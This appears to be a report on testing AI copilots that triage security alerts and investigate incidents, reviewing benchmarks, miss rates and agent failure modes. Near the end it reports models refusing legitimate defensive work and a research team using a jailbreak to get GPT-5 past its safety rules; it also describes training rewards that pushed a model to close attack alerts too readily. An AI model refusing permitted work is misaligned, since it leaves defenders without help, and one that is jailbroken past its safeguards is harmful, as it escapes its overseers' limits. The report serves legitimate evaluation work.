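Suppose the copilot catches all n staged attacks. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Unless n is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

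| Staged attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A vendor needs about 300 staged attacks with no misses to support a claim that its copilot misses fewer than 1% of attacks. With one miss in 300, the vendor could only claim a miss rate below about 1.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. Running the same password spray 300 times with different account names is closer to one test than to 300, because whatever lets the copilot recognise the first spray will probably let it recognise the rest. Testers should vary the method, the machine, the time of day and the harmless activity around the attack.

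Even with 300 well-varied tests, the calculation holds only for the kinds of attack the testers sampled, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Before June 2023, a team could have staged 300 mailbox break-ins with stolen passwords, and a copilot might have caught them all by looking for failed sign-ins or unfamiliar devices. That result would have been almost no help in predicting how it would treat the State Department's alerts, which came from sign-in tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft key.

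A team can get some evidence by asking outsiders to design attacks that neither the vendor nor the team's engineers have used to tune the copilot. Any attack the copilot misses is informative. Catching them all is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the copilot would miss attacks that nobody has thought of.

### A sequence of tests

A sensible first step is to run the copilot on live alerts without letting it close them or take any other action. Elastic's product does not close alerts automatically unless the customer enables this, and the company suggests starting by having it add notes and tags, then comparing these with analysts' decisions. The comparison is fairer if analysts record their verdicts before seeing the copilot's.

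This stage is good for finding broken connections to data sources, missing local knowledge and frequent disagreements, but it usually includes too few attacks to measure recall. Stellar Cyber's documentation gives the example of reviewing verdicts on critical alerts for a week before extending automation to high-severity ones. If a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and 0.01% of them come from attacks, it would receive about seven attack alerts in a week. Even if the copilot caught all seven, its miss rate could still be as high as 35%.

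The team should next test the copilot with staged attacks, while analysts are still reviewing everything. It should report the results separately for each type of attack and each level of severity, because a good overall figure can hide a serious weakness. For example, a copilot that catches all 290 phishing emails but none of ten attacks on the company's sign-in server has a recall of 97%. Splitting the results also shows how little evidence there is for each type. If the team divides 300 attacks evenly among ten types, a perfect score on the 30 attacks of each type shows only that the miss rate for that type is probably below 9.5%. Showing a miss rate below 1% for every type would take about 3,000 attacks, so most teams will have to focus on the attacks that would hurt them most.

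The results go out of date. In Khanna and colleagues' study, precision fell within weeks although nobody had changed the model, presumably because the alerts had changed. Stellar Cyber's product adjusts its criteria for similar alerts when an analyst overrides a verdict, and it sends summaries of alerts to an outside language model that runs under an OpenAI licence. A change to the criteria or to the language model could alter which alerts the product closes.

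A team should therefore repeat the tests at regular intervals and after each update to the model, its instructions or its data sources. It can save the logs from staged attacks and replay them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed company records through a live SIEM and found that every approach they tested before designing their own missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts. Replays show whether an update has broken something that used to work. But if engineers have adjusted the copilot after each failure, it will tend to do better on the old attacks than on new ones, so every round of tests should include some attacks that nobody has used for tuning.

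## Why do copilots close alerts that belong to real attacks, and can better design prevent it?

Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search their agents ran as well as every verdict, so their study is the best evidence so far on why agents dismiss real attacks. Agents that dismissed an attack could usually have found signs of it, because another agent with the same tools often caught the same attack. They tended to search for the wrong thing or stop too early, and then treated the lack of records as a sign that nothing had happened. Better instructions and a fixed policy on what the model may close seem to reduce the number of missed attacks, though the tests so far involve simple attacks or simulated data.

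### One model, five procedures

The researchers, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, call their test ALERT-BENCH. They started with a public set of logs that covers four days and includes a staged attack in several steps. They fed the logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the alerts that its detection rules raised. They counted 225 as part of the attack, based on the notes that accompany the logs, and the other 1,022 as harmless.

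An agent received one alert at a time and had to escalate or dismiss it. It could search the SIEM for related alerts, look up an account or internet address, count events and check for unusual patterns. The agent had to find the evidence itself, whereas SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), supplies a selected file of evidence with each alert.

The researchers ran GPT-4.1 on every alert with five common procedures.

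| Procedure | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict, then revises it | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
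| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest procedure, missed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

Between them, the five caught 199 of the attack alerts, or 88%. A centre could run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flagged, but its analysts would then receive 342 alerts, 143 of them harmless.

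The table counts missed alerts, not missed attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one kind of web scan, so an analyst would very probably have noticed the scan. If an intruder sets off only one or two alerts, a wrong dismissal is much more likely to hide the whole attack.

### When a search finds nothing

An attacker looking for forgotten pages on a company's web server can use a program that requests thousands of guessed addresses, such as `/old-backup/` and `/admin-test/`. This is called directory enumeration, and it produced 126 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample. The server answers the bad requests with errors, and a detection rule raises an alert for each error.

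The agent gets the alert for `/old-backup/`. It searches the surrounding hour for other requests for that page and finds none, because the attacker's program tries each address only once. It then searches for failed logins on the server and finds none, because the attacker hasn't tried to log in yet. The agent concludes that this was a single failed request with no related activity, probably from a broken link, and dismisses the alert.

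Both searches returned accurate results. But a search for the sender's IP address would have shown thousands of failed requests made within a few minutes. An agent that repeats the narrow search for each alert could dismiss every request in the scan.

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6% respectively. More searching often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned records, but only 11.9% after two searches returned none.

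ReAct missed 25 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, although both used the same model and tools. The whole difference came from investigations that found no records, since each missed 47 attack alerts after finding at least one. This suggests that empty searches were not just a sign of difficult alerts. ReAct seems to have done worse because its searches came back empty more often and it treated the empty results as evidence that the alerts were harmless.

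Better searches would not have prevented every miss. Across the five procedures, about two-thirds of the 602 misses came after at least one search had returned a record.

Agents outside security have similar trouble with unhelpful searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching the web, and blocked the pages that supported the right answer. Every model then did worse than it had without search.

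Changing how the search tool reports an empty result may help. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the tool returned an explicit message when it could not answer a question. Messages that gave the agent instructions worked better than ones that explained the problem, and a bare "null" worked about as badly as an empty list. Agents that followed the message gave 84% fewer invented answers. But two of the newest models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, tended to ignore it and answer from memory.

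Nobody tested that message on security alerts, but a SIEM tool could return a similar one instead of an empty list. It could state that no record matched this page address and that the agent should search for the sender before deciding. A model can't remember a company's logs, but it could still ignore the message and rely on a general assumption, such as that most web errors are harmless.

A centre can also check for this mistake directly. *GroundEval* (2026), a general test for AI agents, includes questions about things that never happened, such as whether anyone wrote a review after an incident. The agent passes only if it looked in the expected places before answering "no". Scoring dismissed alerts this way would reveal careless investigations even when the alerts turned out to be harmless.

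### Why a second look can make things worse

Asking the model to check its work introduced more errors than it corrected in both procedures that tried it. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Self-Refine's review mostly changed dismissals into escalations, which raised false positives from 8 to 65 without catching more attacks overall. Chain-of-Verification's review changed many verdicts in both directions, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

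In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed the verdict, the model had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the same evidence. Tsegai and colleagues attribute these changes to the model reviewing its verdict in the same conversation that produced it. That is plausible, but the request for criticism may also contribute, because a model told to look for mistakes may report one even when there is none.

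A review is more likely to help if it brings in new information. For the `/old-backup/` alert, a useful reviewer would check whether anyone had searched for the sender's address and, if not, run that search instead of rereading the two empty results.

### Too little work before closing

Since analysts may never reopen a dismissed alert, an agent should investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. None of the five procedures required this. Agents averaged between 14% fewer and 25% more searches before a dismissal than before an escalation.

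In four of the five procedures, the agent had also found less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of this difference is expected, since an incriminating record is a good reason to escalate. But the low counts also mean that the agents often closed alerts after finding almost nothing.

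Newer models have a similar weakness in other kinds of work. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 656 tasks in fields such as customer service, healthcare and infrastructure. In 175 of them, the agent had to complete a set of checks and then take no action, which resembles dismissing a false alarm after a proper investigation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.4% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65.7%, each running in its own company's agent software.

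Both models scored above 96% when they only had to judge a proposed action from supplied information. They were much less reliable when they had to gather the information themselves, and a common failure was to stop before finishing the checks. Moving from GPT-4.1 to a newer model may not solve this problem, although nobody has published results for a newer model on the five ALERT-BENCH procedures.

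Training can also encourage an agent to close alerts too readily. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a small model received rewards during training according to its verdicts:

| Model's decision | Alert is harmless | Alert is from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns an average of 1 − 2p and sending it for review earns an average of 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. Under the earlier cost rule, the threshold for a serious attack might be thousands of times lower.

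Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not trained on. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. According to the study, the reward is a likely but unproven explanation. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results.

### A committed verdict, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues built their own system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct the faults they had found. It divides the work among three roles, each a separate use of the language model with its own instructions.

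The Strategist investigates by deciding what to search for. An ordinary program runs each search and saves the result in a log that nobody can overwrite. The log records a search that found nothing differently from one that failed to run. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite the records that support it.

The Adversary then checks the verdict against the records, without access to the Strategist's private reasoning. It can agree, object that a record contradicts the verdict, or object that important evidence is missing. Requiring a committed verdict first gives the Adversary a definite claim to test.

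The Judge reads the verdict, the objection and the evidence, then either decides or asks for another round of searches, with up to three rounds allowed. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it. Under its instructions, the absence of related threats is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

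In one example from the paper, an employee's account logged in to the company's mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that all seven came from the same internal address, with no failed attempts, and that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge agreed and correctly dismissed the alert.

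AIDA missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were harmless. It also caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five earlier procedures had missed. As intended, AIDA searched more before dismissing an alert (4.8 tool calls on average) than before escalating one (2.3). An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with about two cents for Direct-Prompt.

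### Which part of AIDA helped?

AIDA's most distinctive feature, the debate between its roles, doesn't explain the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time correctly changing an escalation to a dismissal. It never reversed the dismissal of a real attack, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered a second round of debate. The Strategist had therefore already reduced the misses to seven before its work was reviewed.

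A smaller test points the same way. The researchers removed roles one at a time and ran each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | False positives | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
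| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The differences in missed attacks are too small to support firm conclusions. The full system had fewer false positives than the Strategist alone, but it used more than five times as many tokens. When the Adversary made the final decision, false positives rose to nine, even though it worked in a separate context. This supports the idea that a model in the role of critic finds too much fault.

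The Strategist's instructions probably account for much of the improvement. They state that a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and tell the model to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result. They also warn that for a scan, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. A centre could add similar instructions to an existing agent at almost no cost. But the study did not test Direct-Prompt or ReAct with these instructions, so it can't separate their effect from that of AIDA's other changes.

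### How far do the results apply?

The sample was unusually easy to sort because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, a better result than AIDA's.

AIDA had no access to the correct answers, but its instructions about scans would have pushed it towards escalating these alerts. In a working centre, broken links and badly written software also cause web errors, so the same instructions could produce many false alarms. The sample can't show how much of AIDA's success came from better investigation and how much from a tendency to escalate web errors.

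There is also little evidence about more serious steps in an attack. Almost all the attack alerts came from directory enumeration or from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Of the other five, AIDA missed all three from a scan for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a centre has more reason to worry about an intruder with administrator rights than about a web scan.

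The researchers also tested AIDA on the same 1,247 alerts whose failures had shaped its design. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts, but those came from the same four days of logs. Attacks produced 18% of the alerts in the sample, a far higher share than in a working centre. At its error rate on harmless alerts, AIDA would wrongly flag about 117 of them on the illustrative day with 10 attack alerts among 10,000.

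Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on logs from a different staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of the 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 22%. The researchers don't report how many of the 20 came from the more serious steps of the attack.

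The one miss was much like the `/old-backup/` example. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a scan and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal. They could have requested a broader search, but neither detected that one was missing.

Results also varied widely by model. On the 300-alert sample, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times the size of Qwen3.5 9B, missed 39% of the attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. Gemma 4 31B missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false positives. The tests did not include the leading models of 2026, so a centre that wants to use one would have to test it itself.

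### Two other structured workflows

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave the model less freedom. Each investigation began with a fixed summary of the network alerts. The model then chose up to four searches from a prepared list, could write one of its own, and had to search the text logs for keywords. Separate calls to the model summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The model could request one more round of searches.

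The researchers invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". They ran the workflow 100 times on logs from an attack on a web server and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. For comparison, they asked each model for a verdict based only on the alert and the initial summary.

| Model | Attack called benign, without workflow | Attack called benign, with workflow | Quiet period called benign, with workflow |
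|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 85% |

The required searches raised the share of runs in which models called the attack malicious from 0% to between 81% and 100%. The attack was easy to recognise once a model looked at the relevant logs, since they included 286 failed logins for one user.

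The "uncertain" verdict gives a model a safe option when it lacks evidence, as long as an analyst reviews the alert. But it can remove the benefit of automation. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but also called the quiet period "uncertain" every time, so analysts would still have had to review every harmless alert. Claude 3 Haiku had the best balance: it never called the attack benign and correctly cleared 89% of the quiet runs. Eilertsen and colleagues tested only one attack, so the results may not apply to others.

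*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used records of real investigations. Most of the researchers work at Fluency Security, which sells SIEM software, and the rest at George Mason University. One agent in their system sorts each alert into one or more workflows, such as unusual logins or new user accounts. Other agents run the searches that each workflow requires, and a final agent writes the verdict. The system escalates the alert if any workflow shows that it needs action.

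CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took about two and a half minutes per alert, compared with the single agent's 45 seconds. The paper lists recall among its measures but doesn't report it. It reports that "false positives" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but defines these as alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action, which are normally called false negatives. Whichever meaning is correct, the published scores imply that CORTEX missed roughly 22% of the alerts that needed action.

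Some of CORTEX's workflows also treat an empty search as a reason to close the alert. For a suspicious Office 365 login, CORTEX looks for other recent high-risk activity by the same user and closes the alert if it finds none, however risky the login seems. That rule would probably dismiss the accountant's alert if the sign-in were the intruder's first step. CORTEX also treats an alert as needing no action if it can't find a record for a guest user, but it escalates if it can't find the record of a user whose login method has changed.

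Another workflow escalates malicious PowerShell commands only when the user is an administrator, so on its own it would dismiss an attack on an ordinary employee's laptop. A centre can inspect and correct choices like these. A fixed procedure makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but any mistake in the procedure will affect every alert of that type.

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

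A centre can also limit the damage from wrong verdicts by taking some decisions away from the model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this in a simulated company. The detection system combined signals about the same person, machine or program into a risk score from 0 to 1. Alerts that scored at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals. Google's Gemini 4 judged the rest, but could close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence.

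Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection system found 127 of 209 attacks. An escalation policy would have sent 102 of these to an analyst whatever Gemini 4 decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In an earlier test without such a policy, the same model had lost 12 of 39 attacks.

Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. The attacks reached analysts because each had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. The system was designed to treat accounts and machines as suspicious if they were connected to a suspicious one, so a single wrong verdict was less likely to hide an attack. Even so, the model missed four attacks in three new simulated periods.

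The confidence limit works only if the model's confidence varies with the evidence. The study's small models gave every answer a confidence of 90%, so the limit never stopped them from closing an alert. Only the other parts of the policy guarded against closing alerts that belonged to real attacks.

Some centres may put a faster, cheaper model in front of the main agent, which then never investigates anything that the first model closes. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this arrangement on web requests rather than SIEM alerts. They trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on several types of attack but left out path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders that a website should share.

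When the filter could escalate no more than 5% of harmless requests, ModernBERT trained without path-traversal attacks escalated only 50% to 81% of them, depending on the training run. It escalated nearly all of them when its training had included that type. Jev and Clef, two commercial models that the researchers did not train on these attacks, escalated at least 97.6% of every type. However, their training data may already have included the attacks, because the examples are public and the companies don't disclose what they train on.

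The simulated company had the same problem at an earlier stage, in its detection rules. Its complete system, with the fixed policy and Gemini 4, caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types its engineers had used to tune those rules. It caught only 14 of 81 attacks of other types, mostly because the rules never raised an alert for the model to judge.

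## How do copilots cope with long or unfamiliar incidents?

The agents in ALERT-BENCH judged one alert at a time, but an analyst handling an incident has to connect many. If the accountant's sign-in came from an intruder, the intruder may add a mailbox rule a day later to hide replies from the bank, then use a colleague's account on a file server two days after that. Different logs record these events, and they may use different names for the same person or machine. The team has to work out how the intruder got in, whether they still have access, and which accounts and machines they reached, because the intruder can carry on if containment misses one account.

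Copilots can answer many of the individual questions in an investigation of a long or unfamiliar incident, but they rarely get the whole incident right. They seem to do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. Most of the evidence comes from staged attacks and training exercises, and none of it measures performance on rare, serious incidents.

### Good triage, incomplete investigations

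*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a paper from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, provides the clearest comparison because it tests some of the same models on both alert triage and incident investigation. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 135 alerts to triage and 25 incidents to investigate, with 229 questions about the incidents. The incidents come from websites that train junior analysts and include ransomware, phishing and a break-in to a Linux server. The evidence might be a recording of network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a malicious file. An agent runs forensic tools on the evidence and answers the questions in order.

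| Model | Attack alerts recognised, of 55 | Harmless alerts recognised, of 80 | Incident questions answered correctly, average per incident | Incidents with every answer correct, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 | 82% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 | 81% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 | 49% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 | 33% | 1 |

GPT-5 sorted 98% of the alerts correctly, but it answered every question correctly in only a fifth of the incidents. Part of the gap is due to the number of questions, which averages about nine per incident. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get all nine right about 17% of the time, or in about four of 25 incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got all the questions right in eight, probably because its mistakes tended to fall in the same incidents. For example, an agent that failed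 to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer later questions about that PDF either. The researchers list this dependence between questions, along with faulty commands, as the main reasons the two leading models failed.

Triage and investigation scores are only roughly comparable. Guessing gets half of the triage verdicts right on average, while an incident question may need a specific address or file name. The triage alerts also all came from network traffic, whereas the investigation exercises included memory and malware. Both leading models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on the hardest memory and malware exercises, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet got full marks on the hardest network exercise.

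Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11% of the questions incorrectly, and stopped without answering or ran out of turns on another 7%. Analysts can tell when a copilot has stopped without answering, but a wrong answer, such as an incorrect address, looks like any other finding and may lead a team that relies on it to isolate the wrong machine.

### Following an attack from log to log

Each SIABench incident comes with a small set of relevant files, but an analyst using a SIEM first has to find the relevant records among everything else. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. Most of them work at Microsoft, which describes using the benchmark to evaluate the AI features in its own security products (Microsoft, 2025).

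The researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company's cloud systems, each modelled on a real attack, and collected 57 tables of logs. In each of the 589 test questions, an agent starts with one alert and a few details from it, and has to find a specific detail of another alert in the same attack. It isn't told how the tables are organised. It might need to find a user's ID in the sign-in logs, then use that ID to look up an account identifier in another table.

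A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong final answer earns partial credit if it contains an intermediate finding. The finding one step before the solution is worth 0.4 points, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o averaged 0.293. Because these averages include partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly.

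The top model scores were lowest on the two longest attacks. No model scored above 0.51 on an attack that lasted nearly eight hours, or above 0.52 on one that lasted more than five days. On the other six, all shorter than an hour and a half, the top scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. This fits the idea that long incidents are harder, but eight attacks are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences between them.

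Wu and colleagues also changed which logs GPT-4o could search, which gives some idea of what happens when an attack gets past the detection rules.

| Logs available | Logs from the attack period only | Full 44 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Without the alerts, GPT-4o's score fell by 18% when it searched the attack period and by 26% when it searched all 44 days. The agent relied on detection rules to find the important records, and a new kind of attack may not trigger any of those rules. The high scores with alerts alone are less meaningful because the researchers built the questions from those alerts. Searching the longer history lowered the score less than one might expect, but many questions mentioned a time, which often identified the day to search.

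Letting an agent try again raised scores. With three worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.354 when it had one attempt and 0.563 when it had up to three attempts. However, the test software used the answer key to decide whether another attempt was needed. A live incident has no answer key, so a team can't expect the same gain from running an investigation three times.

CyberSOCEval, a 2025 benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, partly through multiple-choice questions. According to Verdict, Microsoft objects that the benchmark doesn't fully capture an agent's work with live, noisy data. The objection is reasonable, though Microsoft has a rival benchmark to promote. A model that can pick the right explanation of a malicious file from a list may still fail to find the file among millions of log records.

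### Guided and unguided investigations in 2026

Newer models have done very well on at least one guided investigation. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from the SIEM vendor Splunk that covers a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

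These scores probably overstate how well the models would handle a new incident. The competition has been public since 2017, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could give a substantial share of the answers without searching any logs. The questions also guided the agent through the investigation. It received background from earlier questions for 23 of the 31, and after a wrong answer it got a hint in exchange for points. The researchers describe the task as closer to follow-up work than to reconstructing an incident from scratch.

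Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 500 more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with 603 calls than DeepSeek v4 Flash did with more than 4,400. Choosing good searches seems to have mattered more than making many.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested AI agents on threat hunting, the search for attacks that no alert has revealed. The agents received between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and had to find the malicious ones without any questions or hints to guide them. The researchers shifted the times and disguised the names in recordings of real attack techniques, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models reported, correctly flagged an average of only 3.8% of malicious events.

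That figure doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.6 missed 96% of attacks, because one attack tool can write hundreds of records and an analyst may need only a few to recognise the tool. The press release from Simbian, the vendor whose lab developed the benchmark, gives an average of 46% of attack evidence detected per tactic. A tactic is a stage or aim of an attack, such as stealing passwords. The two figures can differ widely because the average gives each tactic equal weight, however many records it has. If a model finds all ten records of one tactic and none of the 990 records of another, it finds an average of 50% of the evidence per tactic but only 1% of the records.

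No model met the researchers' standard for working unsupervised, which was to find at least half of the evidence for every tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough by themselves, so independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests.

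The gap between 93.9% and 3.8% is far too large for the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to explain. The tasks and scoring differed, and the competition's answers were public. Even so, a centre should be wary of using results from guided exercises to predict how a copilot would perform when nobody knows what happened.

Other researchers give models more help than they would have in a live incident. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on 51 sets of computer logs, 15 of them entirely harmless. They assumed that an analyst already had an alert showing which logs were relevant. The tasks were judging alerts and finding stolen data, ways for an intruder to regain access, and movement to other machines. Several models did well at finding stolen data, but on the other tasks they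 often reported harmless activity as an attack. When they identified a real attack, their explanations were usually accurate.

One of these attacks produced more than 1.2 million log lines in five minutes, which preprocessing reduced to about 5,200. The shorter version improved some models' results on every task. But the longest set of logs covered only 36 minutes, so the study doesn't test whether a model can connect events several days apart. *HIDBench* (2026) found large performance gaps among nine leading models. It uses sections of log centred on the attack so that the text fits within a model's limits, whereas a copilot in a real incident would also have to find the right section.

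Some models also refused to do defensive work. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused in five of its 93 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 refused in two, while the three GPT-5.6 models never refused. The SIABench team used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, to make GPT-5 complete every exercise. Evidence from an attack contains malicious code and stolen passwords, so a centre should check for refusals before relying on a copilot in an emergency.

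### Writing up an incident

A model can summarise an incident incorrectly even when analysts have already investigated it. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this final step, writing the summary, at Google with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the notes from each investigation to summarise. The experiments ran from July to December 2024, so the model is now several generations old.

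Fifteen analysts compared the model's summaries with the ones people had written at the time. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary in 61% and the model's in 39%. They reported that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and introduced factual errors in 42%. They criticised the accuracy of the human summaries in only 4%.

Some errors could have affected what a reader did next. One summary implied that security software had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another stated that the owner of a project was improving its security, which was not in the notes. The model had the most trouble with malware incidents. For these, analysts preferred the human version in 79% of comparisons and found important details missing from the model's version in 62%.

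The instructions may have caused some of the omissions. Gemini had to write two or three sentences for a junior colleague and avoid technical words, but analysts then objected to missing technical details. A better prompt or a newer model might have helped.

Summaries drafted by the model and edited by analysts did best. Analysts edited 75 drafts, and two colleagues who had not taken part earlier compared them with the original human summaries. The colleagues preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%, and rated the rest about equal. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The people who wrote the originals were doing their normal work and may have been in a hurry, while the editors knew they were in a study of summaries. Some participants also wrote new summaries from scratch, which would have been a fairer comparison, but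 the two colleagues did not assess those.

Editing a draft summary took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing one from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. Analysts made at least a small factual correction to 59% of the drafts. One participant valued writing summaries because it made them check that they had followed every lead. A team that hands over the writing could lose that check, which would matter most in a long incident with many leads.

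The study covered five common types of incident, which made up about half of the team's investigations. Its results therefore apply best to familiar cases such as phishing and exposed passwords.

### Why unfamiliar incidents are harder

A centre has few or no past examples of a rare incident, and examples can improve a model's results. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.26 with basic instructions, 0.35 with three worked examples, and 0.39 with similar past cases and rules learned from practice questions. Another model, o3-mini, gained much less. These results suggest, but do not show, that a copilot would do worse on a centre's first ransomware attack than on its fiftieth phishing email. ModernBERT's weaker results on an attack type left out of its training support this inference.

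The effect of missing local knowledge is also inferred. SIABench excludes questions that need outside information, and every answer in ExCyTIn-Bench is in its database, so neither includes a case like the Illinois water pump, where the explanation was that a contractor was on holiday. In a long incident, the same problem can come up dozens of times, because the team has to decide which of an account's actions were the owner's and which were the intruder's.

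Sometimes the evidence was never logged. In June 2023, only Microsoft customers with a more expensive licence had the mailbox log that exposed the intrusion at the State Department. A copilot at an organisation without that log couldn't have found the same activity, however well it searched. SIABench assumes that all the necessary evidence is intact and accessible, so it does not measure this problem. Removing the alerts from ExCyTIn-Bench only partly tests for missing evidence, because the raw records were still there.

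Attackers can also imitate normal administration by using a real employee's password, running tools already on the machine, and working during office hours. Anand and colleagues found that models were very sensitive to unusual names and large amounts of activity, which produced many false positives. An intruder who uses ordinary names and works slowly would presumably attract less suspicion, though the study did not test that directly.

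### FireEye and the second phone

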